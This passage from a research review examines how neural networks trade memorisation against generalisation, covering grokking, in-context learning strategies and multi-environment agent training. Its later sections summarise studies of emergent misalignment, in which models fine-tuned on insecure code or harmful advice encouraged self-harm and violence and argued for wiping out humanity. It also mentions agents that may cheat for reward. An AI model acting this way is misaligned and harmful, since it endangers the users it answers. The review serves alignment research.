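Having room to memorise the table delayed generalisation, often by just a few epochs, but almost never prevented it. Across all the primes, Song and Ye report 17,360 runs trained on half of the table. In 13,407 of them, the network memorised the training examples first and generalised afterwards. Another 3,583 generalised without a delay. Only one memorised and then failed to generalise in the time allowed. The remaining 369, all unfinished, did neither.

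Song and Ye also found that the trained networks relied on a structured solution rather than thousands of separate answers. Modular division has a repeating structure that a network can represent with a small number of frequencies. When they removed the four to nine strongest frequencies from the final layer of ten networks, median accuracy fell from 99.5 percent to 53 percent. When they kept only those frequencies, it was 94 percent.

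Weight decay is a large part of why these networks generalised. At p = 113, the time to generalise was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the weight decay, so weight decay 100 times stronger made generalisation about ten times faster.

Another large set of experiments also gives size a minor role. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained simple feedforward networks with between 100,000 and 960,000 parameters, varying their width, the share of the table, the step size and the weight decay across 384 combinations. Among the 297 runs that generalised, the time to do so followed

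time ∝ width^−0.27 × data^−2.04 × (weight decay)^−0.64,

with a further term for the step size. Doubling the data made generalisation about four times faster, and doubling the width made it only 1.2 times faster. In 14 runs with a noticeable delay, the overall size of the parameters always fell between memorising and generalising, to a median of 42 percent of its earlier value. That is what one would expect if weight decay were dismantling a costly table.

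Kataria used only three widths and a single run per combination, so the exponent for width is imprecise. The exponent also disagrees with Song and Ye's formula, in which doubling the width roughly quadruples the parameters and makes generalisation nearly five times faster. The two studies used different designs, and Song and Ye included much smaller networks, where extra parameters may help most. Larger networks generalised sooner in both studies, and neither found that extra capacity keeps a network in its memorised state.

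More training data doesn't always help. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) cites work on parity (judging whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones) in which networks generalised from smaller datasets but failed to learn a larger one within the same training budget.

### Does generalisation begin when memory fills up?

These results conflict with a simple reading of the language-model experiments described earlier. Morris and colleagues found that their networks memorised text until they ran out of capacity, "at which point 'grokking' begins", but networks trained on modular arithmetic generalised with at least half of their capacity unused.

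Part of the conflict comes from two meanings of "grokking". Morris and colleagues use it for the point at which a full network starts to share information between examples. Song and Ye use it for a delay between memorising and generalising, which appears in networks with a lot of spare capacity. In Song and Ye's sense, a nearly full network is less likely to grok because it probably finds the rule before it memorises the examples.

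The training data also differed. Web text contains many partial patterns and many details that no rule explains, so memorising a passage keeps reducing the training loss even after the network has learned the grammar in it. One rule explains every entry in a division table, so a network that has learned the rule no longer needs memorised answers, and weight decay can remove them. A full memory may therefore be the main pressure toward sharing in text, while in arithmetic a much weaker pressure is enough.

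In both sets of results, a dataset that is large relative to the network favours general solutions, and the effect strengthens as the capacity fraction rises. The preference verdicts that help to shape a large language model take up a tiny fraction of its capacity. At such a low fraction, Song and Ye's formula gives a memorisation time of only a few epochs.

That calculation suggests that a large model could learn its verdicts case by case almost at once, but the formula describes networks that start from random weights. A pretrained model's existing concepts could make the general solution just as quick to learn. Song and Ye did not measure how long pretrained models take to learn either solution, and they name realistic tasks as the next step. They also trained each network on only one task, so they could not test what happens when many tasks share the same parameters.

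### Values without an exact rule

Division follows a rule with no exceptions, and the researchers know what it is. Values may not follow such a rule. The earlier rule about sharing information, for example, gave the wrong answer in 200 cases. People who expect compression to distort an AI's values worry about cases where a simple rule conflicts with the correct answer, and these experiments included no such cases.

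Even a short exact formula does not guarantee that a network will generalise. Power and colleagues tried a range of operations, including x³ + xy² + y modulo 97. Their network never generalised on that one, even when trained on 95 percent of the table, and memorised the examples instead. It did learn some rules with more complicated structure, such as dividing if y was odd and subtracting if y was even. An exception that follows from a recognisable feature, such as y being even, can become part of the rule, but exceptions with no shared feature have to be memorised individually.

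A network's design can also prevent it from learning a rule. In *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026) studied an unusual network whose hidden units raise their input to a fixed power k. For small whole numbers m and n, it can represent the task ma + nb only if m + n = k. With k = 3, for instance, it can learn 2a + b but not a + b, however wide it is. The algebra correctly predicted success or failure in 99.8 percent of 585 runs. When the network couldn't represent the rule, it couldn't memorise the training examples either. An ordinary network memorised the training examples for all of the same tasks and, on the harder ones, generalised much later.

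Practical language models are far more flexible than that network, so they can probably represent most rules that people can state. Varma and colleagues point to a different obstacle. The sudden switch in grokking requires a wide gap between an inefficient lookup table and an efficient rule, with nothing in between, but realistic tasks involve many circuits that vary in how quickly they form and how efficient they are. There are many intermediate solutions between a separate verdict for every request and a single principle of honesty, such as one rule for medical questions and another for business secrets. Weight decay might favour some of these over separate verdicts without producing the single principle, and a network with spare capacity could keep several of them alongside its individual exceptions.

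## How a widening range of tasks changes what is learned

The grokking experiments trained each network on a single task with one exact rule. A language model learns a huge number of tasks with the same parameters, and developers keep adding tasks. A broad principle saves more capacity as tasks become more diverse, so this growth could maintain the pressure toward compact encoding that extra parameters would otherwise relieve.

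### Two ways to predict the next ball

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied how task diversity affects what small transformers learn. In their simplest setting, each task was an urn holding eight types of ball in its own fixed proportions. They generated D urns at random, with D ranging from 4 to 4,096. For each training sequence, they drew balls with replacement from one urn, and the network predicted each ball from the earlier draws. The network wasn't told which urn it was seeing, so it had to adapt to the sequence. Adapting in this way, without any change to the weights, is called in-context learning.

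They compared each network with two idealised strategies. The memorising predictor knows the proportions in all D training urns. It weights each urn by how well it explains the draws so far, and then averages their proportions. The generalising predictor knows nothing about particular urns and treats every mixture as equally likely at the start. It puts the chance that the next ball is of type k at

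(draws of type k so far + 1) / (all draws so far + 8).

If 4 of the first 10 balls are red, the chance of another red is 5/18, or 28 percent. This method works for any urn, including new ones, but it needs more draws to become accurate. The memorising predictor is more accurate on the training urns but can be badly wrong on others.

The other two settings have the same structure. In one, linear regression, each task is a hidden set of weights that turns a list of numbers into an output. In the other, the network labels a noisy item, either from memorized training items or by copying the label of a similar item earlier in the sequence.

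The urns are closer to the problem of values than the division table is, because the division table had an exact rule. The generalising predictor is a lossy compression of the training urns, so a network that adopts it predicts those urns less well than it could.

### What an extra urn costs

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the choice between the strategies as a trade-off between fit and complexity. They write the balance as

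η = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β).

N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much better the memorising predictor does on the training tasks. K_M and K_G are the lengths in bits of the memorising and generalising programs. γ, α and β are constants fitted to the networks' behaviour. γ scales the evidence, α reflects how inefficiently networks learn from data, and β sets how heavily complexity counts. The weight on memorising is 1/(1 + e^−η), so the two strategies have equal weight when η is zero.

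Each predictor's program length is estimated as the compressed size of its code and any data it needs. K_M grows with D because the memorising predictor needs a table of every urn, while K_G stays the same because the generalising predictor needs only the counting rule.

For example, with eight ball types and 32 bits per number, each urn takes 256 bits to store. Over 128 draws, a predictor that isn't given the urn in advance loses about 13 bits compared with one that is. The memorising predictor only has to identify which of D urns the draws come from, so it loses at most log2 D bits. Its advantage over the first predictor therefore shrinks as its table grows.

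| Training urns | Size of the table | Advantage per sequence | Sequences before the table pays for itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1,024 bits | about 11 bits | about 90 |
| 64 | 16,384 bits | about 7 bits | about 2,300 |
| 4,096 | 1,048,576 bits | 2 or 3 bits | about 400,000 |

The last column models the choice as a simple two-part code for an ideal learner. Real networks memorise much more slowly. A typical run contained 6.4 million sequences, enough for an ideal learner to memorise all 4,096 urns, yet networks trained on the most urns were still generalising at the end. Without the constant α, which accounts for this delay, the formula predicts memorisation far too early.

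Wurgaft and colleagues fitted three constants to each set of 11 training runs. Their formula closely reproduced the networks' predictions in all three settings, including for combinations of D and N left out of the fitting, and in linear regression it explained 97 percent of the variation on average. Their measure of complexity, the length of a compressed Python program, is cruder than these results suggest, because it need not match how hard the same strategy is for a transformer to implement. In three of the classification conditions, the formula fitted well only after the researchers multiplied the generalising program's length by five.

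### A threshold, and a drift back to memorising

For a fixed amount of training, networks trained on few tasks ended up close to the memorising predictor and those trained on many ended up close to the generalising one, with a rapid change between the two as the number of tasks grew. At intermediate diversity, networks first generalised, then drifted back toward memorising as training continued, so they became worse at new tasks.

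The formula accounts for the drift. Early in training N is small, so the complexity term dominates and favours the simple strategy. As evidence accumulates, the complexity term stays fixed, and eventually the memorising strategy's better fit outweighs its greater complexity. This happens when η reaches zero, at a time that grows faster than linearly with D. To observe the drift at higher diversity, they trained networks on 256 urns for 2 million steps and on 512 urns for 10 million. The last two transitions they observed came later than the formula predicted.

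*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) reaches a similar result in a mathematical model of documents drawn from a mix of topics. The amount of data needed to learn the general solution doesn't depend on the number of topics, so above a certain diversity the general solution comes first. The more topics there are, the longer it lasts before the specialised solution replaces it.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) had discovered the threshold earlier, in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They trained transformers on linear regression with up to about a million different tasks, and in their main network the threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, more examples per task pushed the network toward the memorising solution. Above it, more examples per task made the network generalise better, even though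 memorising would have given a lower training loss. Each doubling of the number of inputs, from 8 to 16 to 32, only doubled the threshold, although the number of tasks needed to cover the possibilities grows exponentially. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but also made predictions worse.

Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the idea that networks above the threshold move only toward the general solution. In their regression networks with 256 and 512 tasks, continued training moved the predictions toward both strategies, but faster toward the memorising one. They expect such networks to end up memorising if training lasts long enough. But they used far fewer tasks than the threshold Raventós and colleagues measured, so their evidence doesn't show what would happen at 32,768 tasks.

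### A race, then a shortage of room

The two accounts may describe different thresholds. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences that move between ten states. Each task is a table giving the chance of moving from any state to any other. A network can generalise by using what followed the current state earlier in the sequence, or it can recognise which training table produced the sequence and recall that table.

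The networks memorised from the start when there were fewer than about 94 tables, but formed the generalising circuit first when there were more. Gibson and colleagues showed that this threshold depends on which circuit develops sooner. When they slowed learning in only the generalising circuit, the threshold roughly doubled, although the network's size and design stayed the same. When they sped up memorising by telling the network which table was in use, the threshold rose tenfold. This resembles the competition between memorising and generalising in modular arithmetic.

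With more than 94 tables, the networks generalised at first and then memorised, and the switch came later the more tables there were. Gibson and colleagues estimated by extrapolation that memorising would never take over beyond about 7,000 tables, while a second method gave about 5,000. They attribute this limit to the network's finite capacity. In a simplified version, the limit grew roughly exponentially with the length of the list of numbers that represents the current task, until that list was long enough to hold a whole table. Removing one hidden layer from the part of the network that turns this list into predictions cut the limit by a factor of ten.

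Limited capacity seems to matter only at the upper threshold. Between the two thresholds, a network with enough room for every table still learns the general solution first and later abandons it. Above the upper threshold, it keeps the general solution because it can't store and retrieve all the special cases.

The urn experiments also show that the early preference for generalising doesn't require limited capacity. The usual urn network had one layer and about 50,000 parameters, so at the rate Song and Ye measured, it could store about 39,000 bits. A table of 256 urns at 10 bits per number takes about 20,000 bits, but a network trained on 256 urns still generalised before it began to memorise.

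### How network size moves the boundary

In all of these experiments, increasing network size either favoured memorising or made no difference. Wurgaft and colleagues widened the hidden layer of the urn networks from 32 units to 512 and found that wider networks memorised at higher levels of diversity. In their formula, the constant β fell exponentially with width, and even a small drop in β can greatly reduce the complexity penalty. For example, if both programs have 2,000 bits of code and the memorising one also needs the table of 4,096 urns, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 cuts the penalty from about 680 to about 160.

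The constant β was meant to represent simplicity bias, so its fall suggests that this bias is weaker in larger networks. But limited capacity would also make a network appear biased toward simplicity, so the fitted β may include some of that effect, which the formula can't separate from simplicity bias.

Raventós and colleagues found that adding width or depth raised the threshold in their small 4-layer network. Adding width to their main network, which had 8 layers and was twice as wide, made no difference. They suggest that the threshold depends on capacity only up to a point. If so, further growth may barely change the threshold in much larger models.

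A single network can also use different strategies for different tasks. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) found that one small transformer can both recall the tasks it trained on and work out new ones from context. It represents new tasks in directions almost at right angles to those it uses for familiar tasks, and the directions for new tasks appear only when training is diverse enough. A model could likewise apply specific verdicts in familiar situations and a general principle in unfamiliar ones.

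### Agents trained in many environments

Developers now train language-model agents in large collections of environments, which are simulated settings with their own tools, rules and automatic scoring. *RLVE* (2025) reports that four models trained on progressively larger collections did better on 50 unseen environments with each expansion. More data alone was not enough to produce this improvement, although a single environment can generate an unlimited amount.

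*Agent-World* (2026) reports that increasing the number of training environments from zero to 1,978 raised the average score on four tests of tool use from 18.4 to 38.5 percent, with smaller gains after 500. In *EnvFactory* (2026), going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85, possibly because the later environments overlapped with earlier ones. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a model trained on 20,000 synthetic coding problems from four environments improved more on mathematics tests than one trained on 25,000 real coding problems.

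These gains are evidence that agents learn something general, because a separate habit for each training environment would not help in an unfamiliar one. But *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) warns that language agents usually train in a narrow set of fixed environments and that their performance often collapses when the rules change. It distinguishes collecting more attempts in a fixed benchmark, adding tasks under the same rules, and building worlds with different rules. In the urn experiments, collecting more attempts corresponds to raising N while D stays fixed, which eventually leads to memorising. A survey, *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025), notes that no single learning strategy handles every case as environments become more diverse, which suggests that agents may need a collection of strategies.

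All of these studies measured how well agents perform, but an agent can have a general skill without having a general motive. It could be good at using unfamiliar tools in any setting and still pursue different goals in coding tasks and in conversation. *The behavioral selection model* predicts that each new environment strengthens the same general motivation. One could test this by training copies of a model on, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 environments and comparing what they do in a new one where cheating gets more reward than honest work.

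Limited capacity alone wouldn't force an agent to merge its motives. An agent that stored a separate set of habits for each of 2,000 environments, at a million bits each, would need 2 billion bits, or about 7 percent of the capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model at 3.6 bits per parameter.

### A world larger than any agent

One reply is that the range of tasks will always grow to fill a model's capacity. In 2024 the reinforcement learning researchers Javed and Sutton proposed the big world hypothesis, which holds that for many problems the world is far larger than the agent. An agent in such a world can't learn a complete solution, so it has to rely on approximations and keep revising them. Growth in computing power may not change this. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that more computing power also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail, so there is more to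 learn. An agent that can't fit all of how the world works into its weights has to choose what to remember and what to forget.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, give a formal version. They treat the agent as a program running inside its environment, much as a pattern of cells can carry out a computation inside Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid-based simulation. The agent occupies a finite part of an unbounded environment, so there is always some behaviour it can't produce, whatever its size. They then define a quantity called interactivity:

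interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour),

where K is the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour. It is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but its past makes that behaviour predictable. They prove that capacity limits an agent's interactivity, and that an agent trying to maximise a practical version of this quantity does worse if it stops learning.

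The proof that such agents are always finite is general, but the proof that they must keep learning applies only to agents that seek interactivity. An agent with a fixed, modest job might learn all it needs and stop. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with a rival, the platonic representation hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024). Under the platonic hypothesis, training on more varied data should lead models toward a shared representation of the reality behind the data, and an agent with that representation could handle new situations without further training.

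If the big world hypothesis is right, capacity will always have some other use, but values may still use too little of it for the competition to affect them. At 3.6 bits per parameter, one percent of a trillion-parameter model could store 36 billion yes/no verdicts, not counting the capacity needed to recognise each case. A freed parameter becomes less useful as models grow. A larger world could slow that decline, but only if there are still valuable things to learn.

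The big world hypothesis may matter more for agents that keep learning after release. An agent that constantly adapts to new environments might lose a value that it rarely used in its recent work, even if that value took up almost no capacity. The small networks of Huang and colleagues similarly lost what they had begun to learn about rare tasks. Larger networks kept more of that learning, so in this case size would help to preserve specific values.

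## Fine-tuning on insecure code with few and many adjustable parameters

The experiments on arithmetic, urns and tool use measured networks' abilities, but the argument about compressed values is about their dispositions. The closest experiments on dispositions use fine-tuning, where researchers can keep the model and training examples the same and change only how many parameters training can adjust. If having few adjustable parameters favours broad solutions, the most restricted training should have the widest effects.

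### A narrow lesson with wide effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with insecure answers. The code had security holes, such as a database query that an attacker could hijack, and the answers didn't mention them. Afterwards the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model encouraged people to give themselves electric shocks, recommended violence to anyone short of money, and argued for wiping out humanity. This spread of harmful behaviour from one narrow kind of harmful training example to unrelated questions is broad misalignment, which the literature calls emergent misalignment.

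The standard test asks the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions many times each, including what it would wish for and how to make a quick buck. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers roughly 20 percent of the time for GPT-4o, about 50 percent for the more recent GPT-4.1, and 4.7 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model with 32 billion parameters. These questions probably exaggerate the effect, because Betley and colleagues picked them for the interesting behaviour they drew out. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that GPT-4o's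 rate was only 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

A network could learn the insecure code case by case, with an unsafe query for database requests, loose permissions for file requests, and so on. It could also learn something more like a rule, which is to answer as someone who wishes the user harm. That rule accounts for the bad code and also applies to questions about money, marriage and power. It takes little capacity to learn if the model can already portray such a character.

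There is good evidence that it does. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes language models as able to act like different "personas", or types of people, depending on their training data. The accompanying paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), compared GPT-4o's internal representations before and after fine-tuning and found a "toxic persona" feature that controlled the broad misalignment more strongly than any other. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports similar features in four open models. Turning up a single one made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent after harmful fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt detected a persona direction in a Qwen model that had not yet been through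 post-training. Turning up such a feature resembles Carlsmith's pointer to a stored concept.

### What LoRA restricts

Full fine-tuning lets training change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable correction to each weight matrix, which makes fine-tuning much cheaper. If a matrix W turns d_in numbers into d_out numbers, LoRA replaces it with

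W + s × B × A,

where A has r rows and d_in columns, B has d_out rows and r columns, and s is a fixed scale. The number r is the LoRA rank. The correction has r × (d_in + d_out) adjustable parameters, so for a matrix with 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, a rank-1 correction has 10,240 of them, against 26 million weights in the matrix itself.

In a rank-1 correction to a matrix, the single row of A measures one property of the incoming numbers, and the single column of B adds one fixed pattern to the output in proportion to how strongly that property is present. Each further rank adds another row and column. Strengthening one persona may need only one such pair, while producing a different flaw for each kind of coding request probably needs several.

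Cundy (2025), of the research organisation FAR.AI, proposed in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* that this restriction causes broad misalignment. He suggested that an update that can't build new features for a specific task amplifies existing ones and so changes the model's personality, which he compared to method acting. He predicted that misalignment would be low at very low ranks, where the model learns almost nothing new, highest at intermediate ranks, and low again at high ranks, where LoRA approximates full fine-tuning and can learn the skill directly.

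### A peak near rank 50

Cundy fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on the insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three random seeds at each. Loss on unseen insecure code fell steadily as rank rose, so the higher-rank models learned the task better. Misalignment started low, peaked at around rank 50 and then declined, as he had predicted.

The effect was small, though, with only about 2 percent of answers misaligned, and most of it came from two questions, about a wish and a quick buck. Some of the other questions showed different patterns across the ranks, and most showed almost no misalignment at any rank. A statistically significant amount of misalignment also remained at high ranks, which shouldn't happen if the restriction were the only cause.

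Two features of the method make the decline at high ranks harder to interpret. Models that learned the task well answered ordinary questions with code more often, and the scoring tends to exclude such answers as incoherent. Above rank 192, Cundy also had to store the model's weights at lower precision to fit them in memory, so those runs differ from the others in more than rank. Memory limits ruled out full fine-tuning.

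### A steady fall from rank 1

Drake and Eberstadt used the same training examples but a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-32B, because coding models tend to answer everything in code. They trained it at ranks 1, 8, 32 and 64 and collected 800 answers from each version. Broad misalignment fell with each increase in rank, from 10.4 percent of answers at rank 1 to 1.3 percent at rank 64. Higher-rank models also answered in code more often, but this doesn't explain the fall, since the misalignment rate among coherent prose answers also dropped, from 15.8 to 3.1 percent.

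Each rank had only one run. The comparison between rank 32 and full fine-tuning is more reliable because it used several seeds. On average, 3.4 percent of answers were misaligned after rank-32 LoRA and 0.3 percent after full fine-tuning. The same contrast appeared in a version of the model without post-training. Changing the step size and training for up to three passes didn't make full fine-tuning spread the misalignment.

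To test whether the persona serves as a shortcut, Drake and Eberstadt measured how the training loss changed when they pushed the model's activations towards it. Before fine-tuning, a push lowered the loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52, while a push in a random direction made almost no difference. After full fine-tuning, the slope was −0.004. They interpret this to mean that fine-tuning with few adjustable parameters uses the persona because it is the easiest way to reduce the loss, while fine-tuning with more of them builds a dedicated skill that makes the persona unnecessary.

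Part of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The slope was −0.37 for secure code, so most of the persona's benefit was unrelated to security holes. The skill was also hard to track across ranks. The measured rate of insecure code was 1.4 percent at both rank 1 and rank 32, although broad misalignment was twice as common at rank 1.

Another experiment supports the shortcut account more directly. In some rank-32 runs, Drake and Eberstadt added a line to the training prompts that presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise that someone had requested. Broad misalignment fell from 4.75 percent to zero. The update had the same number of adjustable parameters, but a malicious character no longer helped to explain the examples. So a tight restriction causes broad misalignment only if a broad disposition would account for the examples.

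### Whether the number of parameters or the rank is the limit

The model's configuration allows a rough count of what a rank-1 update could store. Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers, each with seven matrices that LoRA adapts. Three of them connect a list of 5,120 numbers with one of 27,648, two connect 5,120 with 5,120, and two connect 5,120 with 1,024. At rank 1, the parameters in each layer come to

3 × 32,768 + 2 × 10,240 + 2 × 6,144 = 131,072,

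or 8.4 million in the whole model.

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured the capacity of LoRA updates by training them on random strings, as Morris and colleagues had done with whole networks. On Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, rank-1 updates stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per adjustable parameter. These are lower bounds, because the amount stored was still rising when training stopped, and the figure could differ for a 32-billion-parameter model. At 2 bits each, 8.4 million parameters would hold about 17 million bits.

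A rank-1 update has capacity for 2,800 bits per example across the 6,000 examples. At Thinking Machines' rate of 1 bit per token, the answers would have to average 2,800 tokens to fill even that. They are code written for ordinary requests and are probably much shorter. At 300 tokens each, memorising them word for word would take 1.8 million bits, about a tenth of the capacity. Learning to write insecure code takes far less, since it doesn't require remembering any particular answer.

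| Update to Qwen2.5-32B | Adjustable parameters | Capacity at 2 bits each | Misaligned answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 8.4 million | 17 million bits | 10.4 percent |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 67 million | 130 million bits | 7.4 percent |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 270 million | 540 million bits | 5.1 percent |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 540 million | 1.1 billion bits | 1.3 percent |
| Full fine-tuning | about 32 billion | about 65 billion bits | 0.3 percent |

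On these numbers, a shortage of parameters can't explain the pattern. Broad misalignment fell steeply between rank 8 and rank 64, even though the rank-8 update already had at least 70 times the capacity needed to memorise everything. Cundy's peak near rank 50 corresponds to more than 400 times that capacity.

Ordinary fine-tuning also uses very little of the available capacity. Tan and colleagues trained a rank-4 update with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 addition problems, and it stored only about 193 bits specific to those problems. When the task required memorizing arbitrary facts, the same kind of update kept 92 percent of the information in two-digit secret codes planted in its training data.

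Results from smaller Qwen models also suggest that having a useful shortcut available matters more than the number of adjustable parameters. Drake and Eberstadt repeated the rank comparison on versions with 14 and 7 billion parameters and found no peak in misalignment at low ranks, with rates at or below about 2 percent throughout. A rank-1 update has about 4.3 million parameters in the 14-billion model and 2.5 million in the 7-billion one, so a shortage of parameters should have affected these models more than the large one. The persona also barely reduced the 7-billion model's loss on insecure code.

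This leaves the rank itself as a more plausible limit. At rank 1, the update to each of the 448 matrices can detect only one property of its input and produce one response, however many parameters the update contains. A narrow skill that must recognise several situations at the same point in the network therefore doesn't fit. This resembles the crowding inside a layer that Shi and colleagues describe.

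Learning speed could also be a limit. Tan and colleagues trained their updates on random strings for at least 16,000 steps, while Drake and Eberstadt made a single pass through 6,000 examples. Thinking Machines found that low-rank updates learn as fast as full fine-tuning at first and then more slowly, with the slowdown starting earlier at lower ranks. A low-rank update might therefore have enough capacity for the narrow skill but too little training to learn it.

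### Disagreement at the lowest ranks

The two rank studies disagree about the lowest ranks. Cundy found little misalignment at rank 2, while Drake and Eberstadt found the most at rank 1. Both found that misalignment declines at high ranks, but in Cundy's study it peaked within the range of ranks over which Drake and Eberstadt saw it drop from 5.1 to 1.3 percent.

Several differences between the experiments could be responsible. Only one of the models specialises in code. Drake and Eberstadt trained and tested on plain text without the usual chat formatting, which in one comparison raised the measured rate from 2.1 to 4.8 percent. Cundy ran three seeds per rank, but his rates were so low that a few answers to two questions could shift the peak.

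The scale of the update may also have depended on rank. Cundy followed the recipe of Betley and colleagues, which sets the scale s to a constant divided by the square root of the rank. Thinking Machines show that if s is a constant divided by the rank, the expected size of the first change to a matrix is the same at every rank. Under square-root scaling, that change grows with the square root of the rank. If the constant stayed the same, a rank-50 update would start out changing the model five times as fast as a rank-2 update, so Cundy's lowest-rank models may have behaved well partly because training had changed them less. Drake and Eberstadt also used square-root scaling, so their high rate at rank 1 is harder to dismiss.

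Their result also fits the idea of recruiting a persona better than Cundy's prediction does. If the broad disposition already exists, a single pair of vectors at each matrix should be enough to strengthen it, even if the update can learn almost nothing new. Domingues and colleagues mention earlier work in which a single rank-1 update was enough to produce broad misalignment.

### Full fine-tuning is a different operation

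Drake and Eberstadt warn against treating full fine-tuning as LoRA with a very high rank. They measured how closely the shift in the model's activations under each kind of training matched the persona direction, on a scale where 1 means exactly towards it, 0 means no more than chance, and −1 means exactly away from it. The value was +0.17 at rank 1, +0.11 at rank 32, +0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 under full fine-tuning.

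The value changed sign under full fine-tuning, though it should have approached zero if full fine-tuning were just the end of the rank series. Full fine-tuning on secure code also moved the model away from the persona, by nearly the same amount when averaged over four seeds. The reversal therefore seems to come from the training method and is weak evidence about how the model learned insecure code. Comparing ranks with one another tests restriction more cleanly than comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning, but the rank series has only one run per rank.

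Thinking Machines' finding that LoRA can match full fine-tuning doesn't settle the matter either. They compared how well models learned the training task, and saw no difference when the LoRA update had enough capacity and covered all the layers. But two models with the same loss on insecure code can still answer a question about marriage differently.

Both rank studies also depend on the eight standard questions, which can miss changes in behaviour. Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of harm, such as deception and discrimination. Models they had fine-tuned on insecure code averaged zero on the standard questions, but their answers became more discriminatory, by 18 percent of the largest possible increase. A rate of 0.3 percent after full fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that the model's dispositions were unchanged.

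### Harmful advice and the distance to misalignment

Full fine-tuning on harmful data can still cause misalignment outside the training topic. Drake and Eberstadt also trained Qwen2.5-32B on 7,049 health questions with openly harmful answers. After full fine-tuning, about 22 percent of its answers to the eight unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with about 1 percent after training on good medical advice. The 7-billion-parameter model reached about 24 percent.

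They explain the contrast by combining capacity with "representational distance", which is how far the natural solution to the training task lies from the internal states that produce broad misalignment. Insecure code is distant because the answers look like ordinary programming. A model with enough adjustable parameters can learn it as a separate skill, while a model with few falls back on the misaligned persona. Harmful medical advice is close, so learning to give it moves the model into the region where it gives harmful answers in general, no matter how many parameters training can adjust.

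They reached this account partly by ruling out others. One was that openly harmful examples simply spread further. They rated four training sets for how explicit the harm was, and the rates didn't follow the ratings:

| Training set | Explicitness of harm (0 to 100) | Misaligned answers after full fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insecure code | 38 | 0.1 percent |
| Bad medical advice | 48 | 21.7 percent |
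| Risky financial advice | 53 | 13.9 percent |
| Advice on extreme sports | 66 | 6.4 percent |

Another candidate explanation was the overall size of the change to the weights. When they penalised large changes, the insecure coding habit disappeared, but broad misalignment never rose above 1.1 percent. They also checked whether full fine-tuning picks up the persona early and drops it later. Misalignment was never above 0.75 percent at the eight points they checked during training, starting from step 11.

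Distance is the weakest part of the account, because their direct measure of it barely separates medical advice from code. As a substitute, they measure how strongly the persona affects the training loss at the end of full fine-tuning. This put the four training sets in the right order, but they measured it on finished models, so it describes the outcome as much as it predicts it. Most of the measurements also come from a single run each.

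The account also implies that the effects of fine-tuning on bad medical advice should spread under LoRA, but they didn't test this combination. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice with rank-32 LoRA, and all 12 became misaligned by their measure. Their test includes questions about harm and safety that are close to the training material, so the result only partly supports the account.

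The medical result also complicates the idea that broad dispositions are compact. Drake and Eberstadt kept only the strongest independent directions of the full weight change, then added more in stages. Misalignment rose with each addition and approached its full rate only when they had restored many directions. In this case the broad disposition was spread across much of the update, so a tight limit on rank could make it harder to learn.

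### GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the effect of size

Results from OpenAI's models are hard to explain with any account that depends on a restricted update. Wang and colleagues fully fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, and it still became broadly misaligned. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code lowered the alignment of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 under full fine-tuning, and of two large Qwen models, one with 397 billion parameters, under rank-32 LoRA.

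Drake and Eberstadt suggest that insecure code lies closer to broad misalignment in GPT-4o than in Qwen2.5-32B, so training on it makes GPT-4o broadly misaligned whatever the fine-tuning method. They can't measure this distance inside GPT-4o and offer the explanation only as a hypothesis. Wang and colleagues provide some support. They found that GPT-4o became misaligned when about a quarter of its health training data was incorrect, but needed about three quarters for code, so code is further from misalignment than health data in that model too. But without a measurement, one can assume a distance that fits almost any result.

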